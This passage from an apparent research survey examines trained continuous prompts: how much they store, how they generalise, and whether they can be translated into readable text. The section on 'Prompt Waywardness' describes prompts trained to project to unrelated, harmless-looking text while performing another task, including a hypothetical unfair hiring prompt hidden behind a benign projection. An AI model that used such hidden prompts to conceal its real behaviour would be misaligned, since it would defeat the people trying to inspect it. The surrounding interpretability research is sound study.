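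These experiments didn't include BERT. The closest match to BERT-base is Pythia-160M, whose vectors also have 768 numbers. One of its vectors carried 501 bits, about 4% of the 12,288 available at 16 bits per number. The model's capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, up to 2,016 tokens in 32 vectors, so five vectors should carry about 2,500 bits. If BERT is similar, an OptiPrompt prompt has about 34 times the capacity of an AutoPrompt string, much less than the 800 times we get by counting stored bits.

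That would leave about three bits for each of 800 training facts. If 60% of the answers in a relation are "French" and the rest are spread evenly over 16 other languages, each answer takes 2.6 bits on average to store, so the whole list might fit. With 500 equally common birthplaces, each answer takes nine bits, and only about a third would fit. Even this overestimates what the prompt can store, because a list of answers is useless unless the network can match each answer to its subject.

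### Can the model recite the text unaided?

Kuratov's group measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output instead. For three Llama models that had reached about 99% accuracy when given the correct tokens, less than 1% of the output now matched the text. The few errors in the first test were almost all in the first two tokens, and when the model continued from its own output, a wrong start made the rest wrong too.

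Tarasov's group therefore trained a vector to produce the first token, then the first two, and so on. They started each stage from the previous vector and stopped when they could no longer get every token right. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens of book text without errors, so the earlier figure of 1,568 was only slightly too high.

Writing the vector as a trained combination of 256 directions raised the average to 1,697 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 335 to 957 for SmolLM2-1.7B. This changes the path gradient descent takes but not how much a vector can hold, so ordinary training had evidently missed better vectors, and the measured capacities are lower bounds.

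A vector that stores a text can make the model worse at using that text. Tarasov's group tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of an opening text. When they put a vector storing the opening text in front of it, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the text itself was still in the prompt. On a test that required written answers, the model no longer produced valid ones, whereas a random vector in the same position did little harm. The number of tokens a model can recite from a vector therefore probably overstates how much information it could use to answer questions.

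### An upper bound from counting outputs

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, approach the capacity from above. (A transformer is the type of network used in BERT, GPT and nearly all other current language models.) Suppose a model can't distinguish two prompts whose numbers all differ by less than some small amount ε. If each number lies between −r and r, a prompt of m vectors with d numbers each has at most

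$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

distinguishable versions. When the model always picks the most probable next token, each version leads to one output. There are |V|ⁿ possible texts of n tokens, so some of them are out of reach once

$$n > m \, \frac{d \ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}.$$

The limit on text length grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Each token beyond that limit divides the share of reachable texts by the vocabulary size.

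The researchers tested prompts of one to five vectors with 20 texts of each length, and required the model to reproduce each text exactly without help. Qwen-2.5-1.5B nearly always succeeded up to a certain length, after which its success rate fell quickly. The length at which it succeeded half the time increased almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors.

Across seven models, the simplest version of the bound allowed 8 to 20 times as many tokens per vector as the experiments achieved. The gap shrank to between 5 and 11 times when the calculation accounted for which vectors the models use and how much easier common tokens are to produce. Some of the remaining gap may be capacity that training failed to find.

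### Counting vectors to measure accessibility

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors to measure something about the model. If one trained vector is enough to make a frozen model do a task, the model was already close to doing it. If the task takes hundreds of vectors, the prompt has to specify much more. Nordby calls the number needed the conditional distance:

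$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n \in \mathbb{N} \mid L(M, D, n) \le T \,\},$$

where L is the loss of model M on data D with n trained vectors, and T is the highest acceptable loss. Many tasks have no obvious threshold, so Nordby mostly looks for the point of saturation, after which another vector hardly helps:

$$S(M, D) = \min\{\, n \in \mathbb{N} \mid L(M, D, n) - L(M, D, n+1) \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

(Nordby prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would count any improvement as saturation.)

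One task was to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. The longest string was "the great and terrible meowster jones", which is nine tokens long. Another was to predict ordinary text, the task for which the models had been trained in the first place. These are the losses for two Pythia models:

| Task | Model | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token | 70M | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
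| Repeat one token | 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens | 70M | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
| Repeat nine tokens | 410M | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Predict ordinary text | 70M | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.41 |
| Predict ordinary text | 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Four vectors are enough for the single-token task, and the larger model achieves most of the improvement with one. No number of vectors improves the prediction of ordinary text. Nordby expected this because pre-training had already optimised the models for that task. He suggests that a large gain would be a warning sign that a model was predicting less well than it could.

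The distances also depend on training. Specifying nine tokens takes about 140 bits, well below the 501 bits that Kuratov's group fit into one vector for Pythia-160M. Yet with one vector, Pythia-160M had a loss of 4.04 on the nine-token string in Nordby's experiment. Nordby's vectors had to work in the middle of many different texts, and Nordby trained them for only 512 steps on a single graphics card. Nordby acknowledges that most of the prompts were still improving when training stopped.

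A large distance can be hard to interpret too. In chess move prediction, Pythia-70M's loss kept falling as vectors were added to the prompt, up to about 512. But even the best setup, Pythia-160M with 1,024 vectors, rarely produced legal moves. Nordby suspects that the extra vectors improved surface features such as the notation, without bringing out any ability to play chess.

Nordby didn't test factual relations, where the class prior would make a short distance ambiguous.

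### What a prompt can't teach a frozen model

Having room for information doesn't mean that a prompt can make the network do anything with it. As Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, trained vectors can do more than tokens but strictly less than training the model's own weights. The reason is the way they affect attention, the step in each layer that mixes information from different positions. Position i gives position j the weight

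$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in \text{content}} e^{s_{ik}} + \sum_{p \in \text{prompt}} e^{s_{ip}}},$$

where s_ij is a score for how relevant j is to i. The prompt adds terms to the denominator, which reduces all the weights on the content by the same factor. If a position gives "Dante" a weight of 60% and "born" 40%, a prompt that attracts half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%. The prompt contributes something of its own to the result, but it can't make "born" count for more than "Dante". In a deep network, a changed result in one layer can alter the scores in the next, so this restriction is strictest for a single layer.

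For a single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples such that no prompt, however long, can make the model reproduce both. The two inputs end in the same token but require different outputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to weaker conditions and also proves a limit for transformers of any depth. The number of input–output pairs that a prompt can make a model memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and it cannot exceed a maximum that applies to prompts of any length.

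These limits are compatible with theorems showing that prompts can make a transformer approximate any function in a very broad class, because those proofs use a transformer designed for the purpose. They therefore reveal little about a network already trained on text. Meyer's group calculated that one such construction, with vectors the size of BERT-base's, would need a prompt with more than $10^{10^{640}}$ components to memorise just two pairs.

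Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied a problem simple enough to calculate the best possible predictions. They trained small networks to predict tosses of coins with all possible biases, then looked for a six-item prompt that would prepare the networks for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A discrete prompt is a sequence of six tosses. After one head in six, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 25%, and after none it is 12.5%, so no discrete prompt gives exactly 20%. Six tosses are also weak evidence, so the next few tosses shift the estimate. Six trained vectors did better than any of the 64 discrete prompts and made the predictions optimal.

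Trained vectors made even networks with random weights predict the coin well. But no prompt could fully adapt the trained networks to a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, although training the weights could. An ideal predictor moves towards a single bias as it gets evidence about a coin, and the trained vectors didn't overcome this tendency. Genewein's group also cite experiments by Petrov and colleagues in which trained prompts brought out skills a model already had but couldn't teach it new ones.

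### Memorising is different from generalising

A cramming experiment tests a vector on the text it was trained on, whereas a factual probe tests a prompt on new subjects, where memorised training answers don't help.

Tarasov's group found that directions trained on one set of passages can work well for memorising those passages but generalise poorly to others. They trained a single set of 256 directions shared across 50 book passages, with a separate set of 256 coefficients for each passage. SmolLM2-1.7B could then reproduce 742 tokens per passage on average. When they kept the directions and trained new coefficients for 50 other passages, the average fell to 8.7 tokens.

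For discrete prompts, a counting argument limits how far training and test results can diverge. Suppose there are M possible prompts and N training facts, drawn at random from the same collection as the test facts. With probability 1 − δ, the training accuracy of every prompt is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its accuracy on the whole collection. With five tokens, 800 facts and δ = 5%, this comes to 19 percentage points. A five-token prompt that does very well on its training facts must therefore do fairly well on new ones. If a continuous prompt has 2,500 usable bits, M is 2²⁵⁰⁰ and the formula gives 104 points, which is no guarantee at all.

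*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for discrete prompts. It also proves a converse, that if a prompt is long enough relative to the number of training examples, there are models and data for which it fits those examples but fails on nearly everything else. For 800 examples and BERT's vocabulary, the paper's formula gives a length of about 330 tokens for a gap of 90 points. AutoPrompt's strings are much shorter, at five or seven tokens.

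Continuous prompts can work on new facts even without a guarantee that they will. OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on test facts from LAMA. But more capacity doesn't always help. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which trains vectors for every layer, results improved with up to 200 positions for summarising texts and up to 10 for describing tables in words, and got slightly worse beyond those lengths.

A prompt needs very little capacity to exploit the class prior, and prompts trained on networks with random weights do little else. When *Probing via Prompting* trained a prefix on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the prefix barely beat always choosing the most common label. OptiPrompt had a similar result with a randomly initialized BERT.

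Capacity matters more for clues in names. A rule such as "if the name contains 'van', answer 'Dutch'" takes about 29 bits, 15 for the token and 14 for the answer. Five tokens can hold two such rules, while five vectors with 2,500 usable bits could hold about 85.

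## Can a trained continuous prompt be translated into words?

If people could read OptiPrompt's five vectors, they could check whether the prompt asks for a person's native language or contains a rule that turns "van" into "Dutch". The simplest way to read a continuous prompt is nearest-token projection, which replaces each trained vector v_j with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest:

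$$\hat{w}_j = \arg\max_{w \in V} \; e(w)^{\top} v_j.$$

Here closeness is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. Researchers also use straight-line distance or the angle between the vectors, and the choice can change the text. In the earlier example with two slots, projecting the trained vectors by straight-line distance gave back "is of", and the probability of "Florence" fell from 91.1% to 9.8%. Projecting by dot product gave "born born", and the probability fell to 0.0004%. Dot products favour long vectors, and "born" has the longest embedding. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports a similar loss with real prompts. The whole gain in performance disappears when the model receives the projected text instead of the vectors.

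### Prompts that project to unrelated text

A projection could lose performance and still hint at what a prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this by trying to train prompts that do one thing and project to a text about another. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L'(v_1, \dots, v_m) = L(v_1, \dots, v_m) + \gamma \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert v_j - e(w_j) \rVert^2,$$

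where L is the loss on the task, w₁ to w_m are the tokens of the unrelated text, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt training. With a very large γ, the vectors end up as the embeddings of the unrelated text, which is useless for the task. A value of 0.01 gave a reasonable compromise.

The frozen model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. Two of the five tasks involved judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and SST-5). The others involved sorting news by topic (AGNews), separating subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and identifying the type of answer a question needs (TREC). The 62 unrelated texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. For comparison, Khashabi's group trained ordinary prompts of the same lengths from the same starting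 points.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt with penalty | Relative loss | Word match with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (five classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

With one prompt, the model sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, though the prompt projected to an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion. With another, it rated film reviews about as well as with an ordinary prompt, though the prompt projected to a line of computer code. The result is weaker for TREC, where the projections matched the chosen texts less closely even though accuracy fell the most. Khashabi and colleagues suspect that effective prompts for TREC are hard to learn.

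Where a match was imperfect, the mismatched word sometimes hinted at the task. In one prompt for film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep". Accuracy also fell more with instructions for other tasks than with random sentences, for example by 3.3% against 0.7% on SST-5, perhaps because the instructions' embeddings already steer the model towards the wrong task.

Khashabi's group then used correct descriptions of each task as the target texts. The average loss was 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the unrelated texts, so keeping the vectors close to a correct description didn't make them work better.

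This is possible because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token. In the two-slot example, a prompt makes "Florence" certain whenever its vectors add up to (1.6, 1.4). By straight-line distance, (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.7) project to "is is"; (1.15, 0.7) and (0.45, 0.7) to "is of"; and (1.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 1.2) to "is city". All three prompts have exactly the same effect on the model. This is even easier in a deep network, because a prompt enters before the first layer and later layers can amplify small differences between vectors.

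The results for different model sizes fit this explanation. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). Prompt length mattered too. With four vectors, the word match stayed below 60%, while with 14 or more it was almost perfect and accuracy hardly fell. OptiPrompt's usual five vectors are near the short end of this range, so it may be harder to make them project to a chosen text, but that wouldn't make their projections informative.

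The experiment shows that a projection need not be faithful to what the prompt makes the model do. Khashabi's group points out that a company could therefore publish a harmless-looking projection of a prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly. But the group trained its prompts with a penalty that ordinary training doesn't use, so the experiment doesn't show what ordinary prompts project to.

### Where ordinary training leaves the vectors

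Ordinary prompts often project to the text that training started from. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined prompts of 256 vectors for six models. Between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token after training. Yet in five of the six models, the vectors had moved a long way, with a median cosine similarity to the starting token of only 0.25 to 0.34. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A vector can move that far and still be nearest to its starting token because tokens are so far apart. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.25 can easily be the highest similarity to any token.

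*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) also found that, in a model that takes both images and text, the nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting ones. If BERT's vectors behave the same way, projecting an OptiPrompt prompt trained from a handwritten template would give back the template's words. Someone could mistake this for a perfect translation, when it would only show how the experimenter had initialised the prompt.

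Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that trained vectors lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warned that comparing the two directly may be misleading. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), for example, the tokens nearest to a prompt trained to make answers concise included "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals" and a Korean word meaning "became". All had a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so none was close. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, likewise found that vectors that carry speech into a language model are far from every token.

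These findings are consistent with the experiment on unrelated texts. Effective prompts exist close to almost any text, but without a penalty, nothing keeps gradient descent near that text.

### Having the model describe its own prompt

Projection also treats each vector as a separate word, although the model may use several vectors together. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced InSPEcT, which has the model describe the prompt as a whole. It runs the same frozen model twice.

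InSPEcT first runs the model on the continuous prompt and records the vectors at the prompt's positions after a chosen layer. It then runs the model on an ordinary text that lists several tasks, such as sorting user feedback into bug reports, feature requests and compliments, and ends with a row of x's. During this second run, it replaces the vectors of the x's at a chosen layer with the recorded ones, and the model continues the text. If the recorded vectors work like a description of a task, the model should add another entry to the list.

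Ramati's group tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat models on the same five tasks as Khashabi's group. For a prompt trained to classify sentiment, InSPEcT produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions contained every class label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. Descriptions were generally better for prompts that had more vectors or did better on their task. The published results leave out TREC, for which both accuracy and descriptions were poor.

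The method depends heavily on the choice of layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues ran it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 possible pairs of layers, and most pairs produced nonsense. Trying them all took about 25 minutes per task. Picking the pair that gives the best description also requires a correct description to compare against, which nobody has when the prompt's purpose is unknown.

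Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts, which is closer to what a factual probe needs. They trained ten prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Certain words in SNLI tend to go with certain answers, so a model can guess from them without comparing the sentences. For instance, "outside" tends to go with "entailment", the label for a sentence that does follow. This time, they used the text in the second run to ask which features the task uses to classify each label. Known shortcut words became more common in the output from the start of training, while other common words and random words became slightly rarer.

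Ramati's group then checked whether the prompts had these biases. If "entailment" is the right answer for 65% of the examples that contain "outside", and the model gives that answer for 70% of them, the bias is five points. The bias was generally positive when the shortcut word appeared in InSPEcT's output, and centred on zero when it didn't. So a description can reveal that a prompt biases the model towards certain answers. But the group already had a list of SNLI's shortcut words from earlier research, and it would be harder to notice an unknown shortcut in the output.

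### Testing a description by using it as a prompt

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, proposed a test for such descriptions. They trained a single vector as a new word for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, in requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer". One vector made the answers short, another made them flattering, and so on for seven behaviours. They put a dozen questions about the new word to the model, and a stronger model condensed the replies into an instruction. Finally, they replaced the vector with this instruction and measured how much of the behaviour remained:

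$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the instruction} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{normal score}}.$$

On average, the vectors themselves closed 92% of the gap and the instructions closed 83%. The one clear failure was for a vector that made the model use the word "like" more often. The instruction closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the vector.

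A text can also pass this test without explaining anything to a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked a model for synonyms of a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although no person would read this as a request to be brief.

The surrounding words may affect how well a model can describe a vector. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports a small test on the same Gemma model. After training, four vectors placed before the user's message had a similar effect to the instruction "Be concise", but the model described them with phrases such as "Rewrite". When the vectors were trained inside short commands such as "Be ___", the model gave the exact instruction. OptiPrompt's vectors have no such command around them, because the input contains only the subject,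 the vectors and the gap.

### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues treated the problem as ordinary translation. They trained thousands of continuous prompts, each made of 20 vectors, on tasks with known descriptions. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model to produce each task's description from its prompt's vectors.

Their first translator learned from 5,500 artificial classification tasks, with a tenth of the prompts held back for testing. Each task had five related labels, which the translator had to list. For a prompt that sorted sentences about the drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, it listed all five, plus "harp", "cello" and "banjo". Its recall, the share of the right labels it listed, was 100% on this task, and its F₁ score was 77%. Over all the test prompts, recall averaged 80% and F₁ 68%, while InSPEcT scored zero.

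The translator often listed the right labels even for prompts that did badly on their task. It named all five labels for a prompt that distinguished pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow with only 41% accuracy. Ramati's group, by contrast, found a link between accuracy and good descriptions. The translator's results suggest that a prompt can specify a task even if the model performs it poorly.

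The second translator learned from a more varied set of 539 language tasks, such as summarising and writing questions. On 96 new tasks, its descriptions had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.238 against the correct ones, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT. (ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.) Their cosine similarity in meaning to the correct descriptions, measured by a separate language model, was 0.427, compared with 0.269 for InSPEcT.

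Some of the translator's errors were so fluent and specific that a reader who didn't know the true tasks would have no reason to doubt them. For the prompt that rates film reviews on a five-point scale, its translation described a task of sorting messages into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For the prompt that separates subjective from objective sentences, its translation gave the right labels but described the texts as reviews of food products on Amazon.

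Kongsomjit's group also used the descriptions as prompts. For each task, they generated ten descriptions, chose the one that worked best on the training examples, and tested it on new ones. The model's answers averaged a ROUGE-L score of 0.22 against the right answers, about 32% of the 0.7 the continuous prompts scored. For InSPEcT's descriptions, the figure was 13%.

Correct descriptions of the tasks did little better than the translations, so bad translation isn't the main reason for the low figure of 32%. On the training tasks, the original written instructions scored only 0.236. Even a correct statement of the task therefore leaves out most of what the continuous prompts had learned. Some of what is missing may be the expected form of the answers, since ROUGE-L gives a correct answer a lower score if its wording differs from the reference answer.

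Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case. They trained a prompt to make a model solve mathematics problems like a version of itself that had received extra training. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' word-by-word predictions. Its main effect is easy to describe. It made the model check its intermediate results, with "But" and "Check" becoming more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely. Yet a written instruction to question and check each result closed only 2.1% of the gap, so this description is accurate but omits nearly everything that makes the prompt effective.

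### What the label "place of birth" would leave out

A translator's label for a prompt can be correct without revealing that the prompt itself supplies some of the right answers. Suppose a test covers the birthplaces of 1,000 people. The model has stored 200 of them, and 50 of the other people were born in London. A prompt that only retrieves stored facts gets 200 right. A prompt that also makes the model answer "London" whenever it has stored nothing gets 250 right. The label "place of birth" is correct for both prompts, although the second supplies 50 of its right answers itself.

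Better training on similar pairs wouldn't help Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator tell the two prompts apart, because both would have "place of birth" as their target text. The group acknowledges that the translator's descriptions cover the task but not how the prompt solves it. They suggest training a translator on tasks made of smaller known steps, so that its descriptions would include those steps. For factual prompts, the equivalent would be to train some prompts on facts chosen so that one answer is common, and to include that answer in the target text.

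Using the label as a prompt would lower the score from 25% towards 20%. The drop would show that the label omits something, but not what it omits, because the missing five points could come from a preference for London or from a better way of eliciting stored facts. OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates on LAMA is ambiguous in the same way, because each template describes its relation more or less correctly. Invented names would test more directly for a preference for London.

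No one has tried these translation methods on the factual prompts that Zhong's group trained. The experiments used mostly classification and general language tasks, so they don't show that the methods would work on factual probes. Classification prompts are probably easier to translate because the training answers are a handful of labels that identify the task, whereas a list of cities would fit place of birth, place of death and work location equally well.

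A further problem is that BERT fills gaps and can't write a description of its own prompts. An experimenter would have to train new factual prompts on a model that continues text, or use a method that keeps the prompt readable during the search. Any description would also need a control like the one in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, which generates descriptions a second time without the trained vectors. If the model still produced "place of birth" when given only the names and the cities, that label would provide no information about the prompt.

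## How much accuracy is lost when an optimised prompt must be readable?

An experimenter can restrict the search to text, preferably text that makes sense, instead of translating a finished continuous prompt. This restriction can lower accuracy, because the best readable prompt can't be more accurate than the best prompt of any kind on the examples used to find it. If the loss is small, there is little reason to probe a model with prompts that nobody understands.

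### Faithfulness and scrutability

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* divides readability into two requirements. Faithfulness is how well a prompt's nearest-token projection can replace the prompt. Scrutability is whether a person can understand the projected text.

The paper proposes three measures of faithfulness, all of which are lower for a more faithful projection. For trained vectors v₁ to v_m and their projected tokens ŵ₁ to ŵ_m, they are:

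- the average squared distance D from each vector to the nearest token embedding,

$$\Delta_D = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{w \in V} D(e(w), v_j)^2;$$

- the average squared difference between the scores ℓ that the model gives each vocabulary token with the vectors and the scores ℓ′ it gives with the projected text, over T output positions,

$$\Delta_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} (\ell_{w,t} - \ell'_{w,t})^2;$$

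- the difference in performance on the task, where L is the loss or the accuracy,

$$\Delta_L = |L(v_1, \dots, v_m) - L(\hat{w}_1, \dots, \hat{w}_m)|.$$

In the earlier two-slot example, the trained vectors are a squared distance of only 0.37 from "is" and "of", but performance differs by 81 percentage points. A small distance can therefore accompany a large difference in performance, as it would for the prompts that Khashabi's group kept close to unrelated texts.

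The paper measures scrutability by the perplexity of the projected text under GPT-2 XL. A discrete prompt is its own projection, so it is perfectly faithful on all three measures and only its scrutability is uncertain.

### PEZ: gradients at tokens, steps between them

One way to keep a gradient search on real tokens is to replace each vector with its nearest token after every step. In the two-slot example, a search with steps of size 0.2 never leaves "is of", because the nearest tokens after each step are still "is" and "of", and the replacement undoes the step.

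Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this problem with an algorithm called PEZ. It keeps the underlying vectors throughout the search, computes the gradient at their nearest tokens, and applies it to the vectors:

$$v_j \leftarrow v_j - \eta \, \nabla_{p_j} L(p_1, \dots, p_m), \qquad p_j = \text{Proj}(v_j).$$

Small steps can now add up. In the example, the second step takes the vectors to (1.48, 1.12) and (0.48, 1.12), which project to "born city". That prompt gives "Florence" a probability of only 0.1%, and the gradient there moves the vectors back. With a step size of 0.01, PEZ takes 36 steps to reach "is city", which gives "Florence" a probability of 48.7%.

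Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with continuous prompts on GPT-2 Large, using ten tokens for PEZ. They also tried adding a fluency term to the loss, with a weight of 0.003, to favour tokens that have a high probability under the model given the preceding ones.

| Prompt | SST-2 (film reviews) | Amazon reviews | AGNews (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 88.1% | 87.7% | 77.1% |
| PEZ with fluency term | 88.1% | 87.8% | 76.9% |
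| Continuous prompt | 93.4% | 94.7% | 92.8% |

Restricting the prompt to tokens lowers accuracy by 5 to 16 points, while the fluency term makes almost no difference. But the term is too weak to make the prompts readable, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the token searches they tried produced coherent English. One of PEZ's prompts for film reviews has words that suit the task but don't form a sentence: "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay".

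The accuracy lost by using tokens also depends on the amount of training data. With four examples per news topic, the continuous prompt scored 79.9% and fluent PEZ 74.2%, a gap of about 6 points instead of 16.

### Rewarding low perplexity

*RLPrompt* uses reinforcement learning to train a small network, attached to a frozen language model, to pick a prompt's tokens one by one. The network is rewarded for prompts that do well on the task. With 16 examples per class, its five-token prompts averaged 75.8% over seven classification tasks on RoBERTa-large, compared with 69.2% for continuous prompts. So discrete prompts can be more accurate than continuous ones when examples are scarce. Unstable training may have lowered the continuous prompts' average, since their accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 10.9 points.

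*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* added a reward for low perplexity to this method and used it to find SST-2 prompts for the small model DistilGPT-2. Guessing on SST-2 would score about 50%.

| Tokens | Weight of perplexity | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
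| 15 | 0 | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 | 0.01 | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager … |

The small perplexity term lowers accuracy by about ten points, but the prompts still make no sense as requests to judge a film review. Repeating a word is an easy way to lower perplexity without adding meaning. The ten-point drop therefore measures the accuracy lost by lowering perplexity, and it doesn't show how much would be lost if a person had to be able to understand the prompt. The paper calls the trade-off between interpretability and performance fundamental, though it also suggests that perplexity may be a poor measure of scrutability.

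The original *RLPrompt* experiments found a larger loss on a different task, rewriting negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa. A fluency constraint cut the prompts' perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving a review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4, below the 64.2 achieved with handwritten prompts.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* also tested PEZ on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, using the model T5-small. The best continuous prompt scored 62%, while PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt. PEZ seems to have failed to converge, as the paper suggests, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a prompt readable. The continuous prompt may simply have made the model answer "yes" every time, since about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes" and the tokens nearest to the prompt's vectors include "yes" repeatedly.

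### Fluent prompts that work

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* that optimising for fluency could raise accuracy. Their method, FluentPrompt, follows the gradient of a loss that combines the task with fluency, and projects the prompt to the nearest tokens after each step. It also adds random noise, which shrinks over time, so that the search finds a variety of prompts. With GPT-2 Large, the fluency term raised average accuracy from 87.6% to 88.9% on SST-2, from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon reviews, and from 74.6% to 76.4% on AGNews.

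The large gain on Amazon reviews probably comes from the search procedure, because PEZ scored almost the same there with and without a fluency term. A fluency term can keep a search away from bad regions even if good prompts don't have to be fluent. Even with the term, the average prompt wasn't very fluent. On SST-2, the term reduced the average log perplexity from 13.75 to 9.86, which is still a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with about 50,000 for guessing evenly among GPT-2's tokens.

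On SST-2, the five-token prompt 'Kubrick, "The Shining' had a perplexity of 13 and reached 87.5% accuracy. A gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million reached 87.6%, and using no prompt gave 66.5%. This is good evidence that a fluent prompt can match an unreadable one on this task.

Yet the Kubrick prompt contains no instruction, and Shi and colleagues found no prompt that described its task. They attribute the prompts' success to their topic and their effect on the model's biases. When the input was a neutral sentence such as "This is a movie review", better prompts tended to make the model's probabilities for the possible labels more even. The rank correlation between evenness and accuracy was 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon reviews and 0.43 on AGNews. The prompt "disappointing." probably works on film reviews because it offsets a bias towards "positive".

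Shi's group then optimised prompts for evenness and topic without using correct labels. These prompts scored 88.2% on SST-2 and 85.3% on Amazon reviews, within about a point of the average for prompts trained with labels. A similar effect in a factual probe would change how often BERT answers "French", and a reader couldn't infer that change from a film title.

### When a readable solution must exist

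Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from ordinary prompts and searched for other token strings with the same effect. They had a chat model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 texts in response to each prompt p\*. Then they used GCG, a relative of AutoPrompt's search, to find a string p that made those texts as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

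$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)} \left[ \log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p) \right].$$

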